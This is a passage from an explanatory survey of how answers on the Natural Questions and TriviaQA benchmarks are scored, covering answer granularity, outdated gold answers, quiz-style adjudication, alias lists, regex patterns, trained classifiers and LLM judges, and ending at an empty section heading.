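An answer can also be correct at several levels of detail. *InFact* (2025) counts the Kapiolani Medical Center, Honolulu and the United States each as a valid answer to where Barack Obama was born. Exact match accepts only the level that the annotators chose. The other rules allow some differences, but not always sensible ones. The table uses June 1979 as the true date of the NBA's adoption of the three-point line.

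| Gold answer | Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | June 1979 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1979 | March 1979 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| June 1979 | 1979 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| June 1979 | March 1979 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Containment match accepts any extra detail, including a wrong month, and rejects a correct answer that is less precise than the key.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, store gold answers at several levels of detail. They had a language model write progressively vaguer versions of each answer and stop before the trivial ones. For a question asking who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the accepted answers are "Alistair MacLean", "Scottish novelist" and "novelist". The cutoff is hard to set, since "novelist" is arguably already a trivial answer to a question about who wrote a novel.

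If vaguer answers count as correct, a model can score well by always being vague, so the score has to reward precision too. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, do this for dates and places of birth and death. A wrong answer scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a correct date scores according to how far it narrows down a span of 1,000 years. If the answer leaves an interval of $\Omega$ years, the score is

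$$G=\frac{\log(1000/\Omega)}{\log(1000\times 365)}.$$

A correct day scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. Suppose a model is certain of the year and thinks a particular day is right with probability $p$. Since a wrong day scores $-1$, giving the day scores $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which beats the 0.54 for the year only if $p$ is above 0.77. Under exact match with a full date as the gold answer, the year scores 0, so the model should always guess the day.

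Ellinger and Groh treat an answer more precise than the key as wrong, because the extra detail can't be checked against the key. Their rule would reject "June 1979" where the key has "1979", though containment match would accept it. The rule suits their data, which usually has full dates, better than it would suit Natural Questions, where an annotator may have marked only a year because the page gave nothing more specific.

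They also trained four models to answer at the level of detail their knowledge supported. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 points, although they did not aim to teach the models new facts. A score that accepts vaguer answers can therefore change a lot without any change in what the model knows.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect on Natural Questions or TriviaQA with recent models. The nearest evidence is from *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), which measured levels of detail on four other benchmarks. A mismatch in detail between response and gold answer predicted failure moderately well, with an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The mismatch may not have caused the failures, since questions with very precise answers are also harder.

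### What quiz organisers do

Quiz organisers have dealt with both problems for decades, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue that benchmark builders should copy them. Organisers try to write questions that allow only one answer. For example, a question about the television doctor Gregory House includes the warning that he is "not Sherlock Holmes, but his address is 221B", to prevent the obvious wrong guess. For dates, they specify "month and year required" or "day and month required", so players know how precise to be.

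Quiz writers also decide in advance how to handle near misses. For the answer "potential energy", one writer instructs the quizmaster to accept "electrical potential energy", to ask for more if the player says "energy", and to reject "potential" alone. Matching answers against a stored list of strings doesn't allow for a follow-up question.

When these precautions fail, people rule on the dispute. In major competitions, the two sides agree on a written summary of the case, and independent experts decide without knowing who is involved. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a contestant answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fibre-optic instrument for looking inside the body, and a panel ruled that this term was also correct, though more general than the expected answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger propose a similar process for benchmarks, with a new, smaller test set every year, all systems submitted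 at once, and a chance for the systems' builders to contest the marking before anyone computes a score.

The EfficientQA organisers, who included Boyd-Graber, held a match between the winning systems and a team of trivia experts. They left out questions that were too ambiguous or depended on the date, and a judge researched every answer. The judge could accept "to pass away" as the meaning of crossing the rainbow bridge, although the answer key listed only "heaven". Some ambiguous questions remained. When asked who said "I'll make mincemeat out of you", the experts looked for whoever coined the phrase, but the answer key listed the cartoon character Klondike Kat.

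In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) tested how clearer questions affect scores. They used a language model to find underspecified questions, which can't be settled without more context, in samples of 1,000 from Natural Questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Another model then rewrote these questions to fit the gold answer. The question in the title comes from Natural Questions. Its gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

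| Model answering | Benchmark | Token F1, original questions | Token F1, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Natural Questions | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | TriviaQA | 76.0% | 74.4% |

The gains on Natural Questions are an upper limit, because the rewriting model was given the gold answer and told to make the question fit it, so the new wording may contain hints as well as clarifications. The detector was also right on only 71% to 77% of labelled questions.

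Of the four benchmarks that Huang and colleagues tested, TriviaQA had the lowest share of flagged questions, 15.9%, as one would expect of questions written for quizzes. One flagged question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key lists Mendelssohn, so Gemini's answer, Wagner, scored 0. At a quiz, the quizmaster could have ruled on that answer, but TriviaQA kept the questions without anyone to do so.

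Natural Questions would be harder to repair in this way, because its vagueness comes from what people type into a search engine. A version with only clear questions would give fairer scores, but it would no longer test how a system handles a vague query. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept this, and say that where a system will face ambiguous questions, the test should give credit for recognising the ambiguity and asking "did you mean...".

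## What happens when the correct answer has changed since the benchmark was made?

A model that gives the current correct answer scores 0 if the gold answer is out of date. Google collected Natural Questions over 2017 and 2018, and most systems that search Wikipedia for NQ-open use a copy from December 2018, as Min and colleagues note in their report on the EfficientQA contest. The baseline systems already scored slightly lower on the contest's own questions, which were from early 2019. TriviaQA came out in 2017, but its questions come from quizzes written earlier.

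Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, list benchmark questions whose answers had changed by 2025, including these four.

| Question | Benchmark | Gold answer | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what city is the next winter olympics in | Natural Questions | Beijing | Milan |
| who is the current minister for environment forest and climate change in india | Natural Questions | Dr. Harsh Vardhan | Bhupender Yadav |
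| What is the name of the current Attorney General for England and Wales? | TriviaQA | Dominic Grieve | Richard Hermer |
| Who is fifth in line to the throne? | TriviaQA | Princess Beatrice | Prince Harry |

A model asked in 2025 for the host of the next Winter Olympics scored 0 for the correct answer, "Milan", and got full marks for "Beijing", which hosted in 2022. By December 2026 the updated answer, "Milan", is wrong too, because those Games took place in February and the next are due in the French Alps in 2030.

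Both TriviaQA answers were presumably correct when the quizzes were held, but they were out of date before the dataset appeared. Dominic Grieve left office in 2014, and Princess Beatrice stopped being fifth in line to the throne when Prince George was born in 2013. The answer key still lists Beatrice, although Prince Harry was fifth in 2017, Prince Louis took his place in 2018, and Harry became fifth again in 2022.

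Containment match hides some outdated gold answers. If the gold answer is "Beijing", the response "Beijing hosted in 2022, and the French Alps are next" passes because it contains "Beijing", even though it mentions the city only as a past host.

### A count of outdated answers

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counted the outdated gold answers in five benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and tested eight language models on them.

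A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first identified the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a verifiable factual answer that can change. It classified each question three times, and the majority label was used. This flagged 798 of 7,830 Natural Questions items and about 250 of 11,313 TriviaQA items.

On 18 and 19 July 2025, the team's software then searched the web for the current answer to each flagged question. It searched Wikipedia first and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer from the pages, but this worked for only 22.3% of the questions. It split each remaining question into two to four smaller ones and searched Google for each. The Qwen model collected facts from the results and judged whether they were sufficient. If they weren't, the software searched again, up to 15 times.

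Finally, Jiang and colleagues asked the eight models the questions. An LLM judge decided whether each response stated the same fact as the gold answer, and whether it stated the same fact as the search answer.

For question $i$ out of $N$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the gold answer, $y_i^*$ the search answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's response. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The paper's three measures are

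$$\text{DDS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i\neq y_i^*],$$

$$\text{EMR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i],$$

$$\text{TAG}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\big).$$

The dataset drift score (DDS) is the share of time-sensitive questions whose gold answer no longer matches the web. The evaluation misleading rate (EMR) is the share on which a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong. The temporal alignment gap (TAG) is positive when a model's answers match the web more often than they match the gold answers. Across the eight models and five benchmarks, 70% of the gaps were positive.

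| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive questions | 10.19% | 2.22% |
| Outdated share of the time-sensitive questions (DDS) | 24.19% | 37.05% |
| Outdated share of the whole benchmark | 2.46% | 0.82% |

The last row, which the paper doesn't give, is the product of the two above it. A reviewer calculated these figures during peer review and asked for them. Jiang and colleagues replied that the figures understate the bias, which arises only within the time-sensitive questions and is large there. That is a fair defence of the measures, but readers of a results table see one score for the whole benchmark. The paper's formula for correcting such a score also multiplies the misleading rate by the time-sensitive share. For GPT-4o-mini, the model with the highest misleading rates on both benchmarks, the correction adds 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA.

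### How far to trust the count

Three annotators checked 105 of the search answers and accepted 89.5% of them. At that rate, about 84 of the 798 search answers for Natural Questions would be wrong. If the correct answer to a question hasn't changed, a wrong search answer makes the gold answer look outdated. The study counts only 193 outdated answers, so these errors could account for a large part of that total.

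Other errors work in the opposite direction. The prompt for deciding when to stop searching told the model to accept evidence even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject old evidence only if it was more than a decade out of date without saying so. A 2019 web page about India's environment minister could pass. The paper says in one place that annotators checked whether the answer was factually correct, and in another that they checked whether it reflected the evidence found. Under the second description, an answer copied accurately from an old page would also pass.

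Jiang and colleagues tested the selection of time-sensitive questions on a sample of 150 and report 100% recall, 90% accuracy and an F1 of 0.909. Those figures imply that 75 of the 150 were time-sensitive and that the model wrongly flagged 15 of the other 75. If it made that mistake on a fifth of all stable questions, it would have flagged far more than 2.22% of TriviaQA, so the sample must have contained unusually tricky stable questions. The sample therefore doesn't show how many of the 798 questions are really time-sensitive.

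#### Questions without a short answer

About half of the 7,830 Natural Questions items have no short answer other than yes or no. Jiang and colleagues don't explain what they used as the gold answer for these. They can't have compared the search answer with a blank, because the judge would then have called about half of the gold answers outdated, and the drift score is only 24%. They may have used the long answer, which is usually a whole paragraph or table, or left those questions out at a later step. Either way, the 2.46% describes a different set of questions from the 3,610 in NQ-open.

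#### Verdicts that contradict each other

The misleading rate has a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini's rate on Natural Questions is 24.06%, or 192 questions, and the drift score is 24.19%, or 193 questions. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model gave the current answer to all but one of the questions whose answers had changed. But only 295 of its responses (36.97%) agreed with the search answers, which leaves 103 correct responses to the 605 questions whose answers had not changed. It isn't believable that the model was right on 99% of the changed facts but only 17% of the unchanged ones.

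The paper's own figures show that the judge contradicted itself. A response can agree with only one of the two answers if the two answers differ, so the share of such responses can't exceed the drift score. Responses that match only the search answer make up the EMR. Responses that match only the gold answer make up $\text{EMR}-\text{TAG}$, because TAG is the difference between the two groups. If the judge is consistent, then

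$$2\cdot\text{EMR}-\text{TAG}\le\text{DDS}.$$

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the gold answer 23.93% of the time, so its TAG is 13.04 points and the left side is 35.08%, well above the limit of 24.19%. At least 87 of the 798 questions must therefore have received contradictory verdicts. Three of the other seven models also exceed the limit, though by less than two points. The judge was right 97% of the time in the team's check, so it must have done worse on these questions. Long gold answers could be one explanation, since a judge might accept two different responses as agreeing with the same paragraph.

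On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's figures stay within the limit, at 32.3% against a drift score of 37.05%.

Two of the eight models tested also helped produce the search answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-14B handled the Google results. On Natural Questions, these two models agreed with the search answers more often than the others did. Jiang and colleagues take the two models' high misleading rates as a sign that newer models are penalised more by outdated answer keys, but some of the agreement may come from comparing the models with their own readings of the evidence.

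It is more plausible to assume that GPT-4o-mini knew the current answer to changed questions about as often as it knew the answer overall, or 37% of the time. The old answer key would then have marked its correct answers wrong on about 9% of the time-sensitive questions, lowering its score on the whole of Natural Questions by 0.9 points instead of 2.5.

### Other counts of changeable questions

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had crowdworkers mark which questions from NQ-open and three other datasets depend on when they are asked, and at least two workers had to agree. The paper estimates that about 16.5% of NQ-open questions have answers that depend on time or place. Other workers then searched Wikipedia and wrote a short timeline for each time-dependent question, with the current answer, the previous one and the dates when each began and ended. Many of the previous answers had lasted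 about a year.

Wang and colleagues left questions out of EVOUNA if they judged that the answers could change. These included questions with words such as "this year" or "last time" and questions about records that might be broken within decades, such as the most goals scored at World Cups, but not questions about the tallest mountain. They also removed questions with badly damaged gold answers, such as a single opening bracket. In all, they dropped 590 of 3,610 questions from NQ-open and 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA, but did not give separate counts for the two reasons.

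| Study | What it counted | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Answer can change | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Zhang and Choi | Answer depends on time or place | 16.5% | not studied |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer can change, or the key is badly damaged | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Answer can change | 18% | 6% |

In all four counts, Natural Questions has several times as many changeable questions as TriviaQA, although the counts use different definitions and samples. People usually ask a search engine about the present and don't give a date. According to *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021), fewer than 5% of Natural Questions items specify a time. TriviaQA questions do so more often, but mostly as a clue to one fixed event, so changing the date wouldn't produce a new question.

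Estimates of how many answers have changed differ. In February 2021, Zhang and Choi found that 209 of 476 time-dependent test questions (44%) had a current answer that took effect after 2018. More than four years later, Jiang and colleagues found 24%. Part of the difference comes from sampling, because Zhang and Choi chose many questions with answers in Wikipedia tables, which often hold changeable facts such as sports records and episode counts. Even so, most answers that had changed by 2021 would still differ from the key in 2025, so the 24% is probably too low. If about 15% of NQ-open depends on time, as Zhang and Choi's pilot tests suggested, and 44% of that had changed, then nearly 7% of its gold answers were outdated in 2021. That is closer to an upper estimate, because their sample favored questions answered in tables.

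#### Questions that depend on place

The correct answer can also depend on where the asker is, though this problem doesn't get worse with time. For example, new states were last created in 1959 in the United States and in 1996 in Nigeria. Natural Questions has few questions like this because annotators tended to reject them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made more by deleting the place from questions that named one. They then tested DPR, a system that searches Wikipedia, without telling it where the asker was. It gave the correct answer for the United States 23.8% of the time, for India 10.0%, and for rarely mentioned places 2.9%. The American figure is based on only 42 questions, but the pattern fits a system that defaults to American answers.

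### Why searching the web costs points

A closed-book model learned its facts from text written up to some date, and much of that text is older. If the answer to a question has changed, the model may give the 2018 answer, a newer one or a mixture, and its answer stays the same until the model is changed. A model with live web search finds today's page, and the more reliably it does this, the more points it loses against an old answer key. That loss grows every year as more answers change, even if the model doesn't.

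In an experiment with two copies of Wikipedia, Zhang and Choi scored systems on the answers that were current in February 2021.

| System | Source of knowledge | Answer unchanged since 2018 | Answer changed since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Wikipedia, December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| DPR | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| DPR, with further training on newer answers | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
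| BART, closed-book | Text up to February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |

With the newer Wikipedia, the right answer to a changed question appeared in DPR's top 50 passages 60.3% of the time, up from 35.4%. But DPR rarely answered correctly from those passages until it had also trained on newer data, perhaps because its original training had taught it the old answers. The updated answers would be marked wrong under the Natural Questions key.

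Models also tend to follow a supplied document over what they learned in training. Jiang and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that come with a passage. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the web more often than the key, by 4.4 points. With the passage, which was often out of date, they matched the key more often, by 14.9 points. Adding the passage shifted seven of the eight models towards the key. The same judge produced these figures, so their exact sizes are doubtful, but an up-to-date web page should likewise shift a model's answers away from an old key.

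Systems that search the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia avoid most of this loss because their source is about as old as the answer key. Of the five systems in EVOUNA, only Bing Chat searched the live web, so it would have been the most likely to lose points for up-to-date answers if Wang and colleagues hadn't removed the questions whose answers can change. With those questions included, comparing a model that searches the live web with a closed-book one would understate the benefit of search.

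### Remedies and their costs

The most direct fix is to put a date in the question. Zhang and Choi added phrases such as "as of 2017". *StreamingQA* (2022) dated questions about past news with either a month and year ("in May 2017") or a relative time, such as a number of weeks ago. The gold answer then stays correct, but adding the date requires knowing when the answer was correct. For Natural Questions, the stored copy of the Wikipedia page narrows down that date. TriviaQA has no equivalent, and its 2017 release date would be wrong for both of the questions in the first table.

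A dated question also tests whether a model can give an answer that has since been replaced. When Zhang and Choi asked DPR for previous answers by putting "previously" in front of each question, it got 6.4% of them right, compared with 19.5% of the current answers. Adding a date to questions whose answers never change also lowered DPR's accuracy from 44.2% to 28.8%, and BART's from 27.2% to 19.5%. Both systems are from 2020, and today's models probably handle dates better.

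Dropping the changeable questions takes less work, and software can do most of it. A small classifier that Zhang and Choi trained agreed with their labels on 93.8% of test questions, about as often as a fresh group of people did. Pletenev and colleagues trained a classifier on questions that users had put to a chat assistant. Its F1 score on English questions was 0.913 out of 1, compared with 0.794 for GPT-4.1. Filtering removes about a sixth of NQ-open, and the resulting score no longer reflects whether a model is up to date. It also misses some cases. After Wang and colleagues had filtered the questions, between 1.2% and 2.1% of each system's responses were still wrong because they gave information that used to be true.

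The third option is to keep the questions and update the key. Jiang and colleagues told their reviewers that searching for all 798 Natural Questions answers cost $49.53, about six cents each, nearly all of it in search fees. But with a tenth of those answers wrong, the new key would contain about 84 errors. The old key has 193 supposedly outdated answers, some of which were counted as outdated because the new answer was wrong. People aren't obviously better at this. In SituatedQA, a second worker accepted only about 70% of the time-dependent answers that the first had collected. Unless somebody collects alternative wordings, each new answer also has only one, so a key updated to "Bhupender Yadav" may still reject "Yadav". The key also needs repeated updates. One updated in July 2025 would have had "Milan" for the Winter Olympics and been wrong seven months later.

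Some newer benchmarks are updated regularly. FreshQA has 600 questions, some with answers that never change and others with answers that change slowly or fast, and its maintainers search the web for the latest answers. RealTime QA publishes new questions about current events at regular intervals. Both need people to maintain them as long as they are in use, and Pletenev and colleagues regard live benchmarks as costly to sustain. Scores also become outdated when the answers change, so a fair comparison requires testing both models at the same time, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn the older one. With FreshQA's 600 questions, the sampling error on a score near 50% is about four points either way, compared with 1.6 for NQ-open. Four points is more than the error that outdated answers seem to cause on Natural Questions for a model that doesn't search the web.

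## Which other ways of scoring have been tried, and how well do they work?

People don't always agree on whether a response is correct. On Natural Questions, pairs of people who graded with the answer key for EVOUNA agreed about 96% of the time, while Kamalloo and colleagues' two judges, who worked without the key, agreed on 86% of the answers. LLM judges are the best automatic method so far. In a 2026 test that included both benchmarks, two of them agreed with a person on 92% to 94% of short answers. LLM judges do worse on long responses and mostly repeat any mistakes in the answer key. Simpler methods need less computation, but each fixes only some of the errors in exact-match scoring.

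### Longer answer lists

The simplest fix is to keep exact match and add more gold answers. *What's in a Name?* adds every alias listed for each gold answer in Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things. For example, the only gold answer in Natural Questions for Apple's chief executive is "Timothy Donald Cook", so "Tim Cook" scores 0. Freebase lists "Tim Cook" as an alias, so the expanded list accepts it.

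| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers with aliases in the database | 72% | 88% |
| Gold answers per question, before and after | 1.7 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 14.0 |
| Exact match score, before and after | 34.9% → 36.4% | 49.9% → 54.7% |

The 4.8-point gain on TriviaQA came from accepting the dataset's own Wikipedia aliases as well as the quiz site's answer. The usual scorer accepts those aliases, so most researchers' scores already include this gain. In a separate run, Freebase aliases raised the TriviaQA score by only 2.4 points.

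Making the answer key more than seven times as long added 1.5 points on Natural Questions, while human judgement adds about 20 points to the scores of similar systems. Different forms of a name make up only 9.3% of the correct answers that exact match rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample, so accepting them should add roughly 2 of those 20 points.

The added answers are nearly always right. For each benchmark, the team checked 50 responses that were marked wrong with the original key but correct with the longer one. They agreed with the new mark in 48 cases on Natural Questions and all 50 on TriviaQA. One debatable case was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", where the gold answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan".

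The typical mistake occurs when a question asks for one particular name. For a SQuAD question about the nickname of Everton football club, the gold answer is "the people's club", and the database adds "Everton F. C." as an alias. A model could then get full marks by repeating the club's name from the question.

### Patterns instead of fixed strings

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `(kate|katherine)( \w+)* mulgrew` matches "kate" or "katherine", then any number of other words, then "mulgrew". It accepts both the gold answer for who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* and the full name that T5 gave. It also accepts "kate winslet and bob mulgrew", so a pattern can accept wrong answers as well as reject right ones.

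The question-answering contests at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, produced answer keys of this kind. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of their systems on 444 questions from the 2002 contest. An earlier clean-up had removed ambiguous and outdated questions. People judged the 1,872 distinct answers the same way as for NQ-open.

The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Their scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, compared with about 24 points too low for exact match on NQ-open. The two figures come from different questions, so not all of the improvement is due to the patterns.

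Those 9.9 points changed the main result. Scored with the patterns, a system built for the 2002 contest got 88.1% and beat every modern one. When people judged the answers, both versions of InstructGPT beat it, by about 2 and 3 points.

Somebody has to write a pattern for every question, and each pattern covers only the variations its writer thought of. For example, a pattern written around "Peking" would not accept "Jicheng".

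### Classifiers trained to compare answers

A classifier can learn from examples which differences between two answers matter. *Tomayto, Tomahto* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, BEM, a version of Google's small language model BERT. BEM was trained on pairs of answers to SQuAD questions, with human judgments of whether the second answer is as good as the first. To count as equivalent, the second answer must keep all the relevant information in the first and add nothing misleading or excessive.

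Given a question, BEM predicts whether a response is equivalent to a gold answer. If there are several gold answers, it compares the response with each, and one match is enough. On NQ-open, BEM accepted 276 (56%) of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected.

It did much worse on questions unlike those in its training data. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) ran it on 1,688 responses to ROPES, a reading test about cause and effect, and compared its verdicts with their own.

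| Scoring method on ROPES | Verdicts that differed from the human ones |
|---|---|
| Token F1, counting 0.5 or more as correct | 51 |
| Token F1, counting 0.7 or more as correct | 100 |
| Exact match | 102 |
| Token F1, counting 0.3 or more as correct | 303 |
| BEM | 702 |

BEM was wrong on 42% of the responses because it accepted answers that are close in meaning but not the same, such as "more" for "less" and "Wednesday" for "Thursday". Many ROPES questions have answers like these, so ROPES is an especially hard test for BEM. The table also shows how much token F1 depends on the cutoff when it is used for yes-or-no scoring.

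Li and colleagues' alternative, CFMatch, takes its definition of a correct answer from the rulebooks of quiz competitions, including *Jeopardy!*, and from the EfficientQA contest. Some of its rules include examples that show the boundary between correct and incorrect answers.

| Rule | Gold answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common aliases count | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | |
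| Less detail is fine if the essential part is there | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | |
| More detail is fine if it is right | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | |
| A single number can't replace a range | 16-20 feet | | 18 feet |

Li and colleagues wrote five to ten examples for each rule, then had GPT-4 produce 4,234 more and check them. GPT-4's verdicts differed from theirs mostly on numbers, such as when it treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. They trained a simple classifier on these examples and combined it with token F1. The combined method takes up less than a megabyte, and they report that it agreed with expert rulings more often than exact match, token F1 or BERT-based classifiers did.

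Its successor, *PEDANTS* (2024), predicts the type of question ("who", "when" and so on) and which of the seven rules applies, then uses both predictions to judge the response. This makes its verdicts easier to explain. PEDANTS handles aliases and differences in the level of detail well, but it is weak on dates and on responses with irrelevant information. The weakness on dates is serious here because dates are common answers in both benchmarks.

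### LLM judges

A language model can judge answers without being trained for the task. The researcher gives it a prompt containing the question, the gold answer and the response, and asks whether the response is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt has four lines, shown here with T5's answer about Red filled in.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | who plays red in orange is the new black |
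| Answer | kate mulgrew |
| Candidate | katherine kiernan maria mulgrew |
| Last line | Is candidate correct? |

"Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models" used InstructGPT as the judge, although it was also one of the models being tested. The paper compared InstructGPT's judgments with those of BEM and of people on 301 questions from NQ-open.

| System | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
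|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 65.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

Across all 12 systems, the judge's scores averaged 2.9 points below the human scores, and BEM's averaged 7.6 points below. Their rankings of the systems were much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.75 for the judge, 0.70 for BEM and 0.23 for exact match. Among the ten specialised systems, which answer in short phrases, the judge reversed the human order of only one of the 45 pairs.

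Most of the judge's ranking errors involved InstructGPT's own answers. The judge scored the zero-shot version 9 points above the few-shot version, while people scored it 4 points below.

To find out why, Kamalloo and colleagues read the 86 zero-shot answers that people had marked wrong and found that 47 contained unsupported claims. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, with the same prompt, accepted 9. The InstructGPT judge's overall score only partly reflects these errors. It marked about 232 of the 301 answers correct, while people marked 215 correct. If the 30 were the only wrong answers it accepted, it must also have rejected about 13 correct ones.

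#### The same judge with a different prompt

Wang and colleagues used the same model, text-davinci-003, as the judge for EVOUNA. They gave it the whole list of gold answers and asked whether the response was correct "according to the question and golden answers". The table shows how often each method agreed with the human verdicts on Natural Questions.

| System that answered | String matching | GPT-3.5 as judge | A second person |
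|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The judge was better than string matching on DPR + FiD's short phrases, about equal to it on the other chat models, and much worse on Bing Chat. Bing Chat's responses contain extra information and unusual formatting. The judge scored Bing Chat at 54.1%, the lowest of the five systems, while people scored it at 79.9%, the highest.

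In this study the judge's usual error was to reject correct answers, the opposite of what Kamalloo and colleagues saw in long responses. Both teams had the same model judge its own zero-shot answers, but the judge's score was 7 points below the human figure in this study and 6 points above it in Kamalloo and colleagues' study. The questions and the human standards differed, but the wording of the prompt probably explains much of the difference.

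Wang and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. Having the judge reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, still below string matching, but lowered its agreement on DPR + FiD's answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking the judge to explain its verdict lowered agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%. The judge also made mistakes that no person would, such as accepting Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the gold answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

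#### Judges on TriviaQA

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses TriviaQA because people rarely disagree about its answers, so when a judge disagrees with them, the judge is probably wrong. It grades nine models' answers to 400 questions with eleven language models, exact match and containment match.

The study measures agreement with Scott's $\pi$ as well as with a plain percentage. If $P_o$ is the observed share of verdicts on which two graders agree, and $\bar p$ is the average of the shares that they each mark correct, then

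$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\bar p^{\,2}+(1-\bar p)^2.$$

$P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that 75% of a model's responses are right and a useless judge accepts every response. The judge agrees with people 75% of the time, but $\bar p$ is 0.875 and $P_e$ is 0.78, so $\pi$ is −0.14, which is worse than chance. The paper multiplies $\pi$ by 100.

| Grader | Scott's π against human verdicts (×100) |
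|---|---|
| People, against their own majority vote | 96 |
| Llama-3 70B, the best judge | about 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 66 |
| Containment match | 64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59 |
| Exact match | about 32 |

Even judges with a $\pi$ above 80 gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of verdicts could still be over 10 points off, because their errors mostly went in one direction. Many judges sometimes rejected a response identical to the gold answer. Running exact match first and sending only the failures to the judge avoids that error without adding judge calls.

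Methods that need little compute ranked models as well as the best judges did. Containment match put the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and Mistral 7B as a judge reached 0.98. This agrees with EVOUNA, where string matching missed about a tenth of every system's correct TriviaQA answers. A judge adds little if the only goal is to find which of several models does better on TriviaQA.

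#### Newer judges

The best recent test on both benchmarks is in *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a study of when a model should revise its answer after a search. One annotator who wasn't an author graded 960 short answers, split equally between NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA, without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Llama 3.3 70B.

The judge agreed with the annotator on 93.2% of the first drafts and 91.6% of the revisions. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the annotator about as often, on 93.8% and 91.7%. The two judges agreed with each other on about 96.5% of the full test set. Either they share some mistakes or the annotator made some, and one annotator's labels aren't enough to tell which. Agreement between the two judges is weak evidence that both are right.

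GPT-OSS-120B was also stricter, marking 2.4 to 2.6 points fewer answers correct in every condition. That drop is about twice the 1.1 to 1.3 points that the paper's method gained over always revising. The gain remained when the judge changed because both methods' scores fell by about the same amount, but comparing one paper's score under the first judge with another's under the second would be misleading.

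A stronger judge doesn't seem to change the results much, although the evidence comes from questions outside these two datasets. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure facts, used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade four leading models. The judge agreed with three human annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of the responses and produced the same ranking. It scored all four models higher than the humans did, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, with the largest gap for its own responses. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used separate prompts for questions with one answer and questions with several, and reports 98.0% agreement on the first type and 99.3% on the second.

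#### When a judge's errors matter

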